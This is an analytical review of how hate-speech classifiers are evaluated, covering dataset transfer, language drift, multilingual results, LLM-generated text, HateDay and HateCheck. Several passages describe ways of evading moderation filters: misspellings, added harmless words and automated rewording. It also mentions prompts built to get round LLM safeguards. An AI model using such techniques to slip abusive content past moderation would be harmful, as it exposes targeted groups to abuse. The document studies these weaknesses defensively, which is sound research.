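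Girón and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models on each of three datasets: Measuring Hate Speech, a large collection of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments; HateXplain, a set of Twitter and Gab posts; and posts from the Stormfront forum. They tested each model on the other two datasets, on HateCheck and on ETHOS, a small set of social media comments. The table gives the AUC on the model's own dataset, then the average AUC on the other four.

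| Trained on | BERT | Mistral, 24 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.89 |
| HateXplain | 0.87 → 0.69 | 0.92 → 0.66 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Stormfront | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.93 → 0.81 | 0.95 → 0.86 |

BERT lost between 0.13 and 0.18 each time. The larger models did well on unfamiliar data after training on the broadest of the three datasets, but not after training on a narrow one. After training on HateXplain, Mistral did slightly worse than BERT on the other datasets, and its AUC on HateCheck was 0.52, close to guessing. A developer who tested it only on HateXplain, where it scored 0.92, would not have seen this problem.

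Girón and colleagues also propose a way to handle changing definitions of hate speech. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group, whether it contains a slur and whether the author endorses the message or only quotes it. A small decision tree then learns from a dataset's labels which combinations of answers count as hate speech there. When the labelling rule changes, a developer can keep the answers and retrain only the tree.

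They argue that this checklist is more robust than fine-tuning, mainly because it keeps a larger fraction of its in-domain AUC on other datasets. But a lower in-domain AUC makes that fraction larger. With the smallest model, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist scored 0.64 in-domain and 0.68 elsewhere, so it kept more than 100%. Fine-tuning the same model gave 0.89 and 0.85. On unfamiliar datasets, fine-tuning had the higher AUC in 16 of 24 comparisons. The checklist did better in the other eight, all after training on HateXplain or Stormfront, so it may be most useful when the only available training data are narrow.

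Another approach is to train one model on many datasets, in the hope that it will work on new ones. To test this, Edman and colleagues retrained their model nine times, each time leaving out the dataset they would test it on. The average score over 17 tasks was 50 for the underlying model without this training, 56 when the tested dataset was left out, and 70 when it was included.

Much of the 14-point gap between 56 and 70 comes from tasks with unusual labels, such as sorting sexist posts into detailed subtypes. On the five tasks that only involve deciding whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynistic, the average was 67 with no training, 73 after training on the other datasets, and 78 when training also included the tested dataset. Training on the other datasets alone therefore gave about half of the improvement.

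On six of the 17 tasks, training on the other datasets made the model worse than no training. Three of these tasks involve deciding whether the abuse has a particular target. The two labels are split almost evenly in one dataset, but 85 to 15 and 88 to 12 in the other two. Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets' creators followed different guidelines or collected their posts differently. The prompts named the categories but didn't define them, so the model had to guess what they meant in an unfamiliar dataset.

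### Later years and new words

Language also changes after a classifier is trained. "Gammon", for example, meant ham before it became a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset and calculated F1 for each year from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 for hateful posts fell over the period while F1 for harmless posts rose. GPT-4o had the best overall results, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones.

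The published scores point to a simpler explanation. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled any post as hateful. For such a model, F1 on the harmless class depends only on q, the share of posts that are harmless:

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

Its score was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which means that the share of hateful posts in the data fell from about 50% to about 29%. With those shares, the other models' error rates can be calculated from their F1 scores. GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from roughly 30% to 36%. Even if neither rate had changed, its F1 for hateful posts would have fallen to about 0.63. The same calculation shows almost no change in either error rate for Perspective or for mT0-large, the model that Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the decline.

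Most of the apparent decay is therefore a change in the label distribution, p(y). This doesn't mean classifiers stay accurate as language changes. According to the paper, all the models had data cutoffs in 2021 or later, so their training data could already have included the language of most of the test years. A classifier trained in 2017 and still in use in 2022 would be a harder case.

A second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces an ordinary expression with a new one from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling", and keeps the meaning. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective in 3%. These results show that an unfamiliar word can change a classification, but they are weak evidence about new slurs, because only about one sentence in twenty appears to have been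 hateful. That estimate is based on the scores of the models that never flagged anything.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four ordinary benchmarks, including HateCheck, and compared those rankings with the rankings from their own two experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19. They conclude that ordinary benchmarks are an unreliable guide to performance on changing language. That may be right, but 20 models are too few to establish it, because all the 90% confidence intervals include zero and most also include a modest positive correlation.

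### Other languages

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. Most of their datasets had roughly equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts, so differences in the share of hateful posts, p(y), should explain little of what they found.

The model trained on English reached a macro F1 of 0.96 on English, but 0.78 on French, 0.74 on Spanish and 0.69 on German. Models trained and tested on the same one of those three languages scored 0.90 or more. More distant pairs did far worse. The model trained on Chinese scored 0.38 on Arabic, where giving every post the same label would score about 0.33. But some pairs lost nothing. The model trained on Urdu matched the Hindi model on Hindi, at 0.85, and models trained on Arabic or Indonesian beat the Persian model on Persian. The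 Persian training set had only about 2,000 posts, less than a quarter the size of the Arabic and Indonesian ones.

Similarity between the languages predicted successful transfer better than the other factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, including when the posts were collected and how large the datasets were. They also hypothesize, based on reading examples, that shared culture plays a part.

Training one model on all 14 languages improved performance on some languages and reduced it on others. Compared with a model trained on that language alone, English, French, German and Spanish gained between 2 and 5 points, while Hindi lost 12, Bengali 13, and Persian and Malay 16 each. Differences in dataset size can't fully explain the losses. When the researchers took 2,000 posts from every language, Persian still lost 13 points, although the mixture contained almost as many Persian posts as the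 Persian model had trained on. Something in the other languages' data made the model's predictions match the Persian labels less often. Those datasets may reflect a different idea of what counts as hateful, or may just contain different kinds of text.

Mixing only languages that had transferred well to each other worked better, with changes between 0 and +6 points. The researchers chose these groups from the same results, so the gains are less surprising. The same groups emerged with two smaller Gemma models, where the average gain was a little over 2 points.

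Heavy training on English alone can also damage a multilingual model. After Edman and colleagues trained a model on 36 English datasets, it generally did worse in other languages than before, particularly on HateCheck cases in Arabic and Hindi. It recognised slurs poorly but remained nearly perfect on harmless text, as one would expect if it had learned English slurs and treated unfamiliar ones as ordinary words. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset mostly avoided this decline.

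### Text written by language models

Classifiers that check the output of language models were trained mostly on posts written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, generated by six language models. Three researchers labelled the texts by hand. More than 90% of the hateful ones came from prompts designed to get round the models' safeguards.

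Most detectors did better on the machine-written text than on human posts. Perspective's macro F1 was 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.68 on the human posts, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.91 and 0.63. The machine-written texts came from six simple prompts, so they were probably less varied. Text from GPT-4 was harder to classify, with Perspective scoring 0.62 and OpenAI's service 0.66. TweetHate, an open classifier trained on a combination of Twitter datasets, scored almost the same on both models' text, 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4.

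In HateBench, Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on text from newer language models. For Perspective, at least, the problem was false alarms. Its accuracy on harmless texts fell from 82% for GPT-3.5 to 46% for GPT-4, which often used profanity for emphasis when praising a group. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective's overall score implies that it still caught nearly all of GPT-4's hateful texts. They also tested deliberate attacks, in which automatic rewording got most hateful texts past the detectors.

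In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the work and got similar overall scores on the original texts, including 0.82 for Perspective both times. They also generated new texts and added three newer models. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS refused most requests and produced nothing hateful, and the old tricks for getting hateful text from GPT-4 no longer worked. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, produced hateful text in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts. The researchers say that detectors still do worse on text from GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on text from older models. For GPT-5 this can only refer to false alarms, because it produced no hateful text for the detectors to miss.

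The scores on the new texts need some caution because GPT-5-mini supplied most of the labels. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 900. OpenAI's latest moderation service scored highest, which Becker and colleagues think may be because the labels also came from an OpenAI model.

Their replication also suggests that the best threshold for a whole dataset can work very badly for one group. The original paper didn't report its thresholds, so the researchers chose the ones that maximised F1. Perspective then correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The original results didn't show this problem, and the researchers attributed it to the thresholds they had chosen.

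### One day on Twitter

None of these tests shows how well a classifier would do on ordinary traffic, because their creators searched for hateful text, generated it or balanced the classes. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead drew 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. They had three people label each tweet.

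On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. At that average rate, only about 11% of the flags from the classifier in the worked example would be correct.

Tonneau and colleagues compared detectors by average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall when posts are ranked from highest to lowest score. The mean across models and languages was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on random tweets. They conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice.

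The low score on Twitter is a real problem for anyone who has to act on the flags, but it doesn't show that the detectors are nine times worse at recognising hate there than in HateCheck. Average precision depends on the share of posts that are hateful, and ranking posts at random would score about that share. More than two thirds of the HateCheck cases are hateful, so random ranking would score almost 70% there, compared with 0.7% on the tweets. The detectors' 9% on the tweets is therefore far better than random ranking, though still far too low for automatic removal.

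Detectors also mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country ranked highest. Training on data with a different ratio of hateful to merely offensive posts does little to teach a detector the difference.

The labelling rule had also changed. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and these attacks made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German. Many other definitions, including the one behind HateCheck, don't list political views among the protected characteristics. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was over-represented among the tweets that the best detector missed, so some of those misses are disagreements about the definition.

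Results from Nigeria also suggest that the definition matters. An open classifier built for Nigerian tweets reached an average precision of 31% there, compared with 9% for Perspective, although Perspective did best almost everywhere else. HateDay's annotation rules drew on the definition that the Nigerian classifier's creators had used. The classifier was also trained on Nigerian tweets, so its advantage may come from the language as much as from the definition. The estimates for single countries are uncertain because even 20,000 tweets contain few hateful ones, with only 31 in the Kenyan sample.

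The researchers chose their detectors in August 2024, and the two language models they prompted had only 8 billion parameters. Current models may well rank tweets better. With the detectors tested, human moderators would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone, to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reviewing 1% would have caught only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most of the samples.

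## What happens when the spelling or wording changes but the meaning does not?

Unlike a switch to another dataset, a misspelling does not change the correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. Some people misspell words on purpose to get abuse past a filter, but people also misspell words by accident, as a joke or when writing in dialect. A classifier therefore has to handle odd spellings in harmless posts too.

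### Lost cues and diluted scores

BERT and similar models split a text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary instead of reading it letter by letter. The vocabulary contains common words whole and rarer words as fragments. Suppose "weather" has a piece of its own. If someone types "waether", the model might receive "wa", "eth" and "er", which also occur in many unrelated words, so it can't apply what it learned about the "weather" piece. The same thing happens to a misspelt insult, though a human reader still recognises it from most of its letters and the rest of the sentence. Older word-based models lose even more information, because they replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker.

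Harmless words added to an abusive post cause a different problem, since the insult stays intact. Take a logistic regression model, which converts its total evidence s into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In an invented example, s starts at −2 and an insult adds 4, so s is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If a misspelling hides the insult, s goes back to −2 and the probability falls to 0.12. If the insult stays but the writer adds ten friendly words that each lower s by 0.3, s is −1 and the probability is 0.27.

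Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) point out in *All You Need is "Love"* that adding hate to a harmless text makes the whole text hateful, but adding harmless words to a hateful text may not make it any less hateful. A classifier that weighs the evidence for both classes against each other misses this asymmetry.

### Early tests on Perspective and research models

In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the rude words in nine sentences from Perspective's demonstration website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). The sentences' toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%.

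Negating each sentence should have lowered its toxicity score but barely did. Perspective gave "It's stupid and wrong" a score of 89% and "It's not stupid and wrong" 83%, but it gave the original only 17% when one word was misspelt.

The researchers picked changes that worked, so their nine sentences show that Perspective could fail but not how often. They also noted that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes to toxic words.

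Gröndahl and colleagues ran a larger test on seven research models. They altered hateful posts by changing the spelling of words, changing the spaces between words, or adding unrelated harmless words. The table gives two of the models' F1 scores for the hateful class. The character model is a logistic regression that counts short sequences of letters in Wikipedia comments. The word model is a neural network trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. "Retrained" means the researchers had added altered copies of both hateful and harmless texts to the training data.

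| Change to the hateful posts | Character model | Character model, retrained | Word model | Word model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
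| Words typical of harmless posts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The harmless test posts stayed the same, so each drop comes entirely from hateful posts the model no longer caught. An F1 of 0.00 means it caught almost none.

The character models held up better than the word models against changed spellings, as expected, because a typo leaves many short letter sequences unchanged. But both character models had been trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word models on tweets, so some of the difference may come from the data.

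Using characters as input gave much less protection against added words. The model least affected by them was word-based and trained on the Davidson tweets. Its F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.45 at worst. Most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive, so ordinary words were weak evidence that a tweet was non-hateful, and adding them did little to lower its hate score.

Jigsaw had updated Perspective by 2018. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the nine edits from the previous year, the edited sentences scored between 38% and 94% for toxicity. But changing the spacing and adding harmless text together still brought all nine sentences below 40%.

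### Correcting the spelling

One defence is to correct a text's spelling before classifying it. When letters were swapped, an ordinary spell checker raised the word model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.67, slightly more than retraining did. For most of the other models, it helped less than retraining. Hosseini and colleagues warned that spell checking could also cause more false alarms. This seems likely if a checker changes an unfamiliar name or slang word into an insult.

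Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, built a more specialised filter that finds disguised versions of listed toxic words in a comment and restores their usual spelling. They generated 1,000 altered versions of each of 24 toxic comments at two levels of severity. Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the comments at the lower level and 22 at the higher. When the filter was applied first, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the lower level and 20 at the higher.

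This is close to a best case, because the researchers had compiled the word list from the same 24 comments. A real service would have to keep such a list up to date. The filter also roughly doubled the processing time.

### Training on altered text

A classifier can be trained on altered text without a list of toxic words, but people may later use alterations that differ from those in training. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, altered English comments in nine ways. Seven changed or abbreviated words, and two surrounded the comment with extra text. BERT models trained on one kind of alteration did well on that kind but poorly on most others, sometimes no better than chance. A model trained on all nine kinds averaged 86% accuracy.

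Nine existing detectors lost between 14% and 36% of their accuracy on the altered comments. Perspective averaged 65% accuracy and OpenAI's moderation service 63%, on a test where guessing would apparently score about 50%. These similar averages hide different weaknesses. OpenAI's service was right on more than 80% of the comments with added text but only about 51% of those with lookalike characters or abbreviations. Perspective was right on about 65% of the comments with added text and did worst on abbreviations, at 51%.

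Kang and colleagues also used a large language model to generate possible meanings for an altered comment and identify parts that might be toxic, then gave its output to a BERT classifier along with the comment. After training on the nine kinds of alteration one after another, the classifier had an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 82% without the language model's output.

The classifier did better on a separate collection of altered posts written by people when trained on 20% to 60% of the artificial examples than when trained on all of them. The researchers think this is because real alterations are milder than the generated ones.

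### Reading bytes instead of words

A later Perspective model, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), is a neural network that reads bytes, the numbers in which computers store text, instead of using a fixed vocabulary. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the model never encounters an unknown one.

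The network still combines bytes into something like word pieces, but it learns how to do so during training. At each position i, it computes a score for blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It converts these scores into weights P that add up to 1, then uses them to average the blocks' numerical representations X:

new representation at i = P₁X₁ + P₂X₂ + P₃X₃ + P₄X₄

Changing one letter mainly affects the blocks near it, whereas with a fixed vocabulary it can change how the whole word is split. The network then averages neighbouring positions to shorten the sequence, which helps make the network fast enough for a public service.

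Lees and colleagues tested the new Perspective model on English comments in which they replaced letters with readable substitutes. They raised the chance of replacing any given letter from 0 to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. On unaltered comments, the new model did about as well as the earlier Perspective model and two multilingual models, mT5-small and a version of BERT. All four got worse as more letters changed, but the new model did best at every level above 0%.

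After further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, the new model regained its original performance, with an AUC of 0.860. mT5-small, trained the same way, reached 0.845, about two points below its result on clean text. Reading bytes therefore helped, but the new model still needed training on altered text to recover fully.

The researchers warn that their test doesn't reproduce a realistic distribution of attacks. At the 50% level, a six-letter word has less than a 2% chance of keeping all its letters, and the test alters harmless words as often as abusive ones. Someone trying to get past a filter would have little reason to alter harmless words, since that makes the message harder to read.

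Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages. The launch didn't affect languages that Perspective already covered, including English, so the good results on English comments don't show how well the English service worked at that time.

### Language models on Korean and Chinese text

Korean and Chinese offer more ways to disguise a word than English does. Writers can replace characters with others that sound or look similar, split them into their parts, or switch to another script. Recent benchmarks show that these disguises still cause problems for large language models.

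Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, altered matching toxic and neutral Korean sentences in the same ways, so that odd spelling was not a clue to the label. After training on ordinary text, XLM-R, a multilingual BERT-type model, had an F1 of 95 on ordinary text but only 54 on altered text. After training on altered text, it scored 96 on ordinary text and 90 on altered text. Small models trained on altered text came close to or beat GPT-4.1, which had only five examples in its prompt.

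These scores show that the altered text still contained the information needed for a correct answer. Three native speakers could also recover it, and they restored altered sentences much more accurately than GPT-4.1 did. But the training and test sentences came from the same set of rules, so the scores don't show how the models would handle a new kind of disguise.

*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 500 Chinese posts that contained sound-alike replacements, half of them offensive. The posts were real rather than generated. The best model, o3-mini, missed 114 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 19 harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.672, while flagging every post would have scored 0.667. That comparison understates its performance, because its accuracy was 73% and flagging every post would have been 50% accurate.

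Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the share of offensive posts it caught from 44% to 37%. One post literally means that a building is sheltered from the wind, but it sounds like a sentence calling someone a crazy idiot. GPT-4o analysed the literal meaning and found nothing offensive. Adding a transcription of the pronunciation to the prompt raised the share it caught to 50%, with only three more false alarms.

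A model can also learn to flag disguised text without understanding it. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten altered toxic examples. For two kinds of alteration, it then caught more than 98% of toxic texts, up from less than 60%. But it flagged more than 30% of normal texts, up from 2%, and native speakers confirmed that it still didn't understand the altered texts.

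If 1% of posts were toxic, these error rates would reduce precision from about 23% to 3%. A test containing only disguised abuse would have made the change look like a large improvement.

In *SinoGlyphBench*, the most recent of these benchmarks, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese texts with visually altered characters. The share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7. The researchers caution against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, since dialect and creative typography also look unusual.

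When the texts were altered, the models were still right on only 76% of those they had originally classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, because some wrong answers became right. On a smaller subset, the models were right about 65% of the time before any alteration. If that also holds for the full set, about 16 of every 100 decisions changed from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right.

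Altering only the words that mattered for the label made 23% of the models' correct decisions wrong. Altering only the other words still made 18% wrong, even though this didn't hide any insults. Part of the problem seems to be that unusual characters anywhere in a text make the models' decisions less stable. Warning the models about deliberate alterations improved their results by less than two points on average.

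### Negation and quotation

Restoring a text's original spelling can at best recover the answer the classifier would have given to the original, even if that answer was wrong. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano needed a second filter for negation, which deleted listed phrases such as "not idiots" before Perspective scored the comment. Such a list won't cover "I don't think anyone here is an idiot", and it doesn't help someone who quotes an insult to object to it.

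Wang and colleagues had the models transcribe the characters in each text and interpret the intended message before choosing a label. In 27% to 39% of all answers, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the texts, the message was roughly right but the label was wrong. Not all of these errors come from the altered characters, because the models also misjudged many unaltered texts. Some of the labels are also debatable, and the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a final version.

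A test that only compares a text with its misspelt copy can't reveal mistakes the classifier makes on both. For example, it would miss the error if a classifier wrongly flagged "They are not idiots" both with and without a typo. HateCheck therefore includes negated and quoted hate as well as misspelt hate.

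## Why do paired test cases reveal failures that ordinary test sets miss?

A classifier that flags any hostile phrase about a group will wrongly flag "Nobody should hate immigrants". Few posts in an ordinary test set look like this, so the mistake hardly affects the score. A paired test puts that sentence beside "Everybody should hate immigrants" and checks whether the classifier gets both right.

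### A shortcut that scores 97%

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 held-out posts, of which 200 are hateful. A crude rule flags every post that contains both an identity term and a hostile word. It flags all 200 hateful posts, but also 30 harmless ones that negate or quote hate. It therefore classifies 970 posts correctly, for an accuracy of 97%.

A classifier that classified posts by their meaning but made occasional mistakes could also score 97%, so a developer can't tell from the score alone whether they have that classifier or the rule. Testing on more posts from the same source wouldn't help, because on 10,000 of them the rule would make about 300 mistakes and still score 97%. A developer who read through the mistakes might notice the pattern, but only if the dataset contained enough negated and quoted hate.

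The rule and the correct labels disagree only on posts like those 30, so a test needs many such posts to reveal the failure. Suppose a test has 100 contrast pairs, each made up of a hateful sentence and a harmless edit that keeps the identity term and the hostile word. The rule flags all 200 sentences, so it is wrong about the 100 harmless ones and gets no pair completely right.

| | Held-out posts | Sentences in pairs | Complete pairs |
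|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 97% | 50% | 0% |
| Program that flags nothing | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Paired tests include both hateful and harmless sentences because a program that flags nothing would get a perfect score on a test made up only of tricky harmless sentences.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argued in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that, in any language dataset, training and test data from one collection share the same gaps. Nobody can fill them all because there are too many possible sentences. But a dataset's creators can edit individual test examples just enough to change the correct label. These small edits leave most of the misleading cues in place, so the cues now point to the wrong answer.

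A contrast set C(x) is a collection of texts x′ close to an original text x, each with its correct label y′. A model f is consistent on the set if

f(x′) = y′ for every x′ in C(x)

In the published results, the model must also classify the original correctly. The researchers let experts judge which edits count as small. They advised against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then target that model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes.

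The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them about harmful language, and models did worse on the edited examples in all ten. The accuracy of a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative fell from 94% to 84%. To check whether the edited examples were just harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, using edits that colleagues had written. Their accuracy on the film reviews barely changed. Their largest drop was 7 points, on a dataset where the model's accuracy dropped 15.

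The clearest sign of a shortcut came from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". On 150 such pairs, the parser attached the phrase correctly in about 65% of the originals and 46% of the edited sentences, but it got both right in only 17% of the pairs. These figures imply that it got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs, as one would expect if it usually ignored the words after "with". If its mistakes on the two sentences had been independent, it would have got both right in about 45 pairs instead of 26.

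When a model is very accurate, the share of pairs it gets entirely right adds little to its separate accuracies on original and edited texts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) compared four language models' pair scores with the scores that independent mistakes would produce. The difference was never more than 0.008, and they concluded that pair scores add little to accuracy on single texts. But a shortcut could hardly have shown up in this comparison. One model was right on about 95.5% of original film reviews and 92.0% of edited ones. Independent mistakes would give it 87.9% of pairs entirely right, and the lowest possible figure is 87.5%, so a shortcut could have lowered its pair score by only about 0.4 percentage points.

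### HateCheck in 2021

HateCheck applies the idea of contrasting cases to hate speech. Röttger and colleagues first interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. From the interviews and a review of earlier research, the researchers listed 59 abilities that a classifier might need, and kept 29. They dropped abilities that depend on images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those where people disagree about what is hateful, such as recognising hateful humour.

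Each of the 29 became a functional test, a set of short cases that checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases and 11 harmless ones. The researchers wrote every harmless case as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as possible. Most cases come from templates with a blank that the researchers filled with the name of each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

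This produced 3,901 cases. Five of ten trained annotators checked each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and everything else from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

They tested two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets, and counted every label except "hateful" as non-hateful. The models had macro F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70 on held-out tweets from their own datasets. They also tested two commercial services: Perspective, using its score for identity attacks, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

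| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Denouncements that quote hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Denouncements that refer to hate | Harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
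| Neutral mentions of a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise of a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective recognised nearly all open dislike but flagged 96% of the sentences that negated hate. Since each of those sentences has a hateful counterpart, Perspective can have classified both sentences correctly in at most about 4% of these pairs. The BERT models did little better. Across the whole suite, they classified about 63% and 60% of cases correctly, less than the 69% they would have got by flagging everything.

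SiftNinja has the best results on most of the harmless tests because it flagged very little of anything. It flagged 9% of the hateful cases and 13% of the harmless ones, so its flags weren't a useful sign of hate. Most of them seem to have depended on particular words. It flagged half of the cases with a hateful slur, but also two thirds of those that used the same word in an innocent sense. Seen alone, its score of 96% on negated hate would wrongly suggest that it could recognize negation.

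The swearing results are also less reassuring than they look. Röttger and colleagues take them as evidence that the BERT models and Perspective can distinguish between different uses of swear words. But the harmless swearing cases don't mention any protected group, so a classifier could pass by flagging texts that name a group and ignoring the rest. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets may have done something like this, since it also flagged 79% of the neutral mentions of protected groups. Perspective flagged only 16%, so this explanation fits it less well.

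The template sentences differ only in the group they mention, so accuracy can also be compared between groups. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets correctly classified about 35% of the template cases that mention women and about 70% of those for each of the other groups. The one trained on the Founta tweets did worst on cases that mention disabled people, classifying 37% correctly. Since the two models have the same architecture, the differences between their results must come largely from the training data. HateCheck can't show whether better data would also fix the failures that both models share, such as those on negation.

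### Tests in other languages

*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 cases by adapting the English ones, changing idioms, slurs and target groups to suit each language. Most of these languages have no direct equivalent for reclaimed slurs or slurs with an innocent second meaning, so the researchers left those tests out.

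They then trained XLM-T, a multilingual model similar to BERT, on hate speech datasets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. On held-out posts, its macro F1 was 0.85 for Spanish and 0.76 for Italian. On the functional tests, it was 0.70 for both, so the apparent advantage in Spanish disappeared. The model scored slightly higher in Mandarin (0.72), although none of its hate speech training data was in Mandarin.

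The model handled negated hate poorly in every language, with accuracy ranging from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin. Training in the language didn't guarantee a better result, as the model scored 34% in Italian and 19% in Portuguese. Polish was the only language in which it correctly classified more than half of the denouncements that quote hate (61%). It also missed open dislike most often in Polish, so it may have done better on denouncements partly because it flagged less.

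Three annotators checked each case, and they disagreed more often than the annotators for the English suite. The language experts concluded that most of the disagreement came from annotators who hadn't applied the guidelines. The researchers removed no cases and published all the annotations, so users can leave out the disputed cases.

### Test cases written by a language model

The sentences in HateCheck average nine words and all follow simple patterns. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) object in *GPT-HateCheck* that people online don't write like this. They add that hate takes different forms for different groups. A template such as "All [group] are stupid" can't represent the claim that immigrants are criminals or that trans people are confused.

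They used GPT-3.5 to write messages for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out those on spelling. They then checked each message with a second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. For negated hate, they first used this model to check that the message contained a negation, then automatically deleted the negating words and used the model again to check whether the remaining text was hate speech. Of the 5,874 messages, 4,731 passed.

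The new messages are less repetitive than the HateCheck cases. Jin and colleagues also report that the new messages are more natural, because another language model could predict them more easily. That is weak evidence of realism, since one language model's writing may well be easy for another to predict. The new messages' labels are also less certain. In a check on part of the dataset, human annotators agreed with the intended hateful or harmless label for 93% of messages, and an expert judged that 89% tested the intended ability. One message attacking heterosexuals is categorized as an attack on an unprotected group, although sexual orientation is a protected characteristic under HateCheck's definition.

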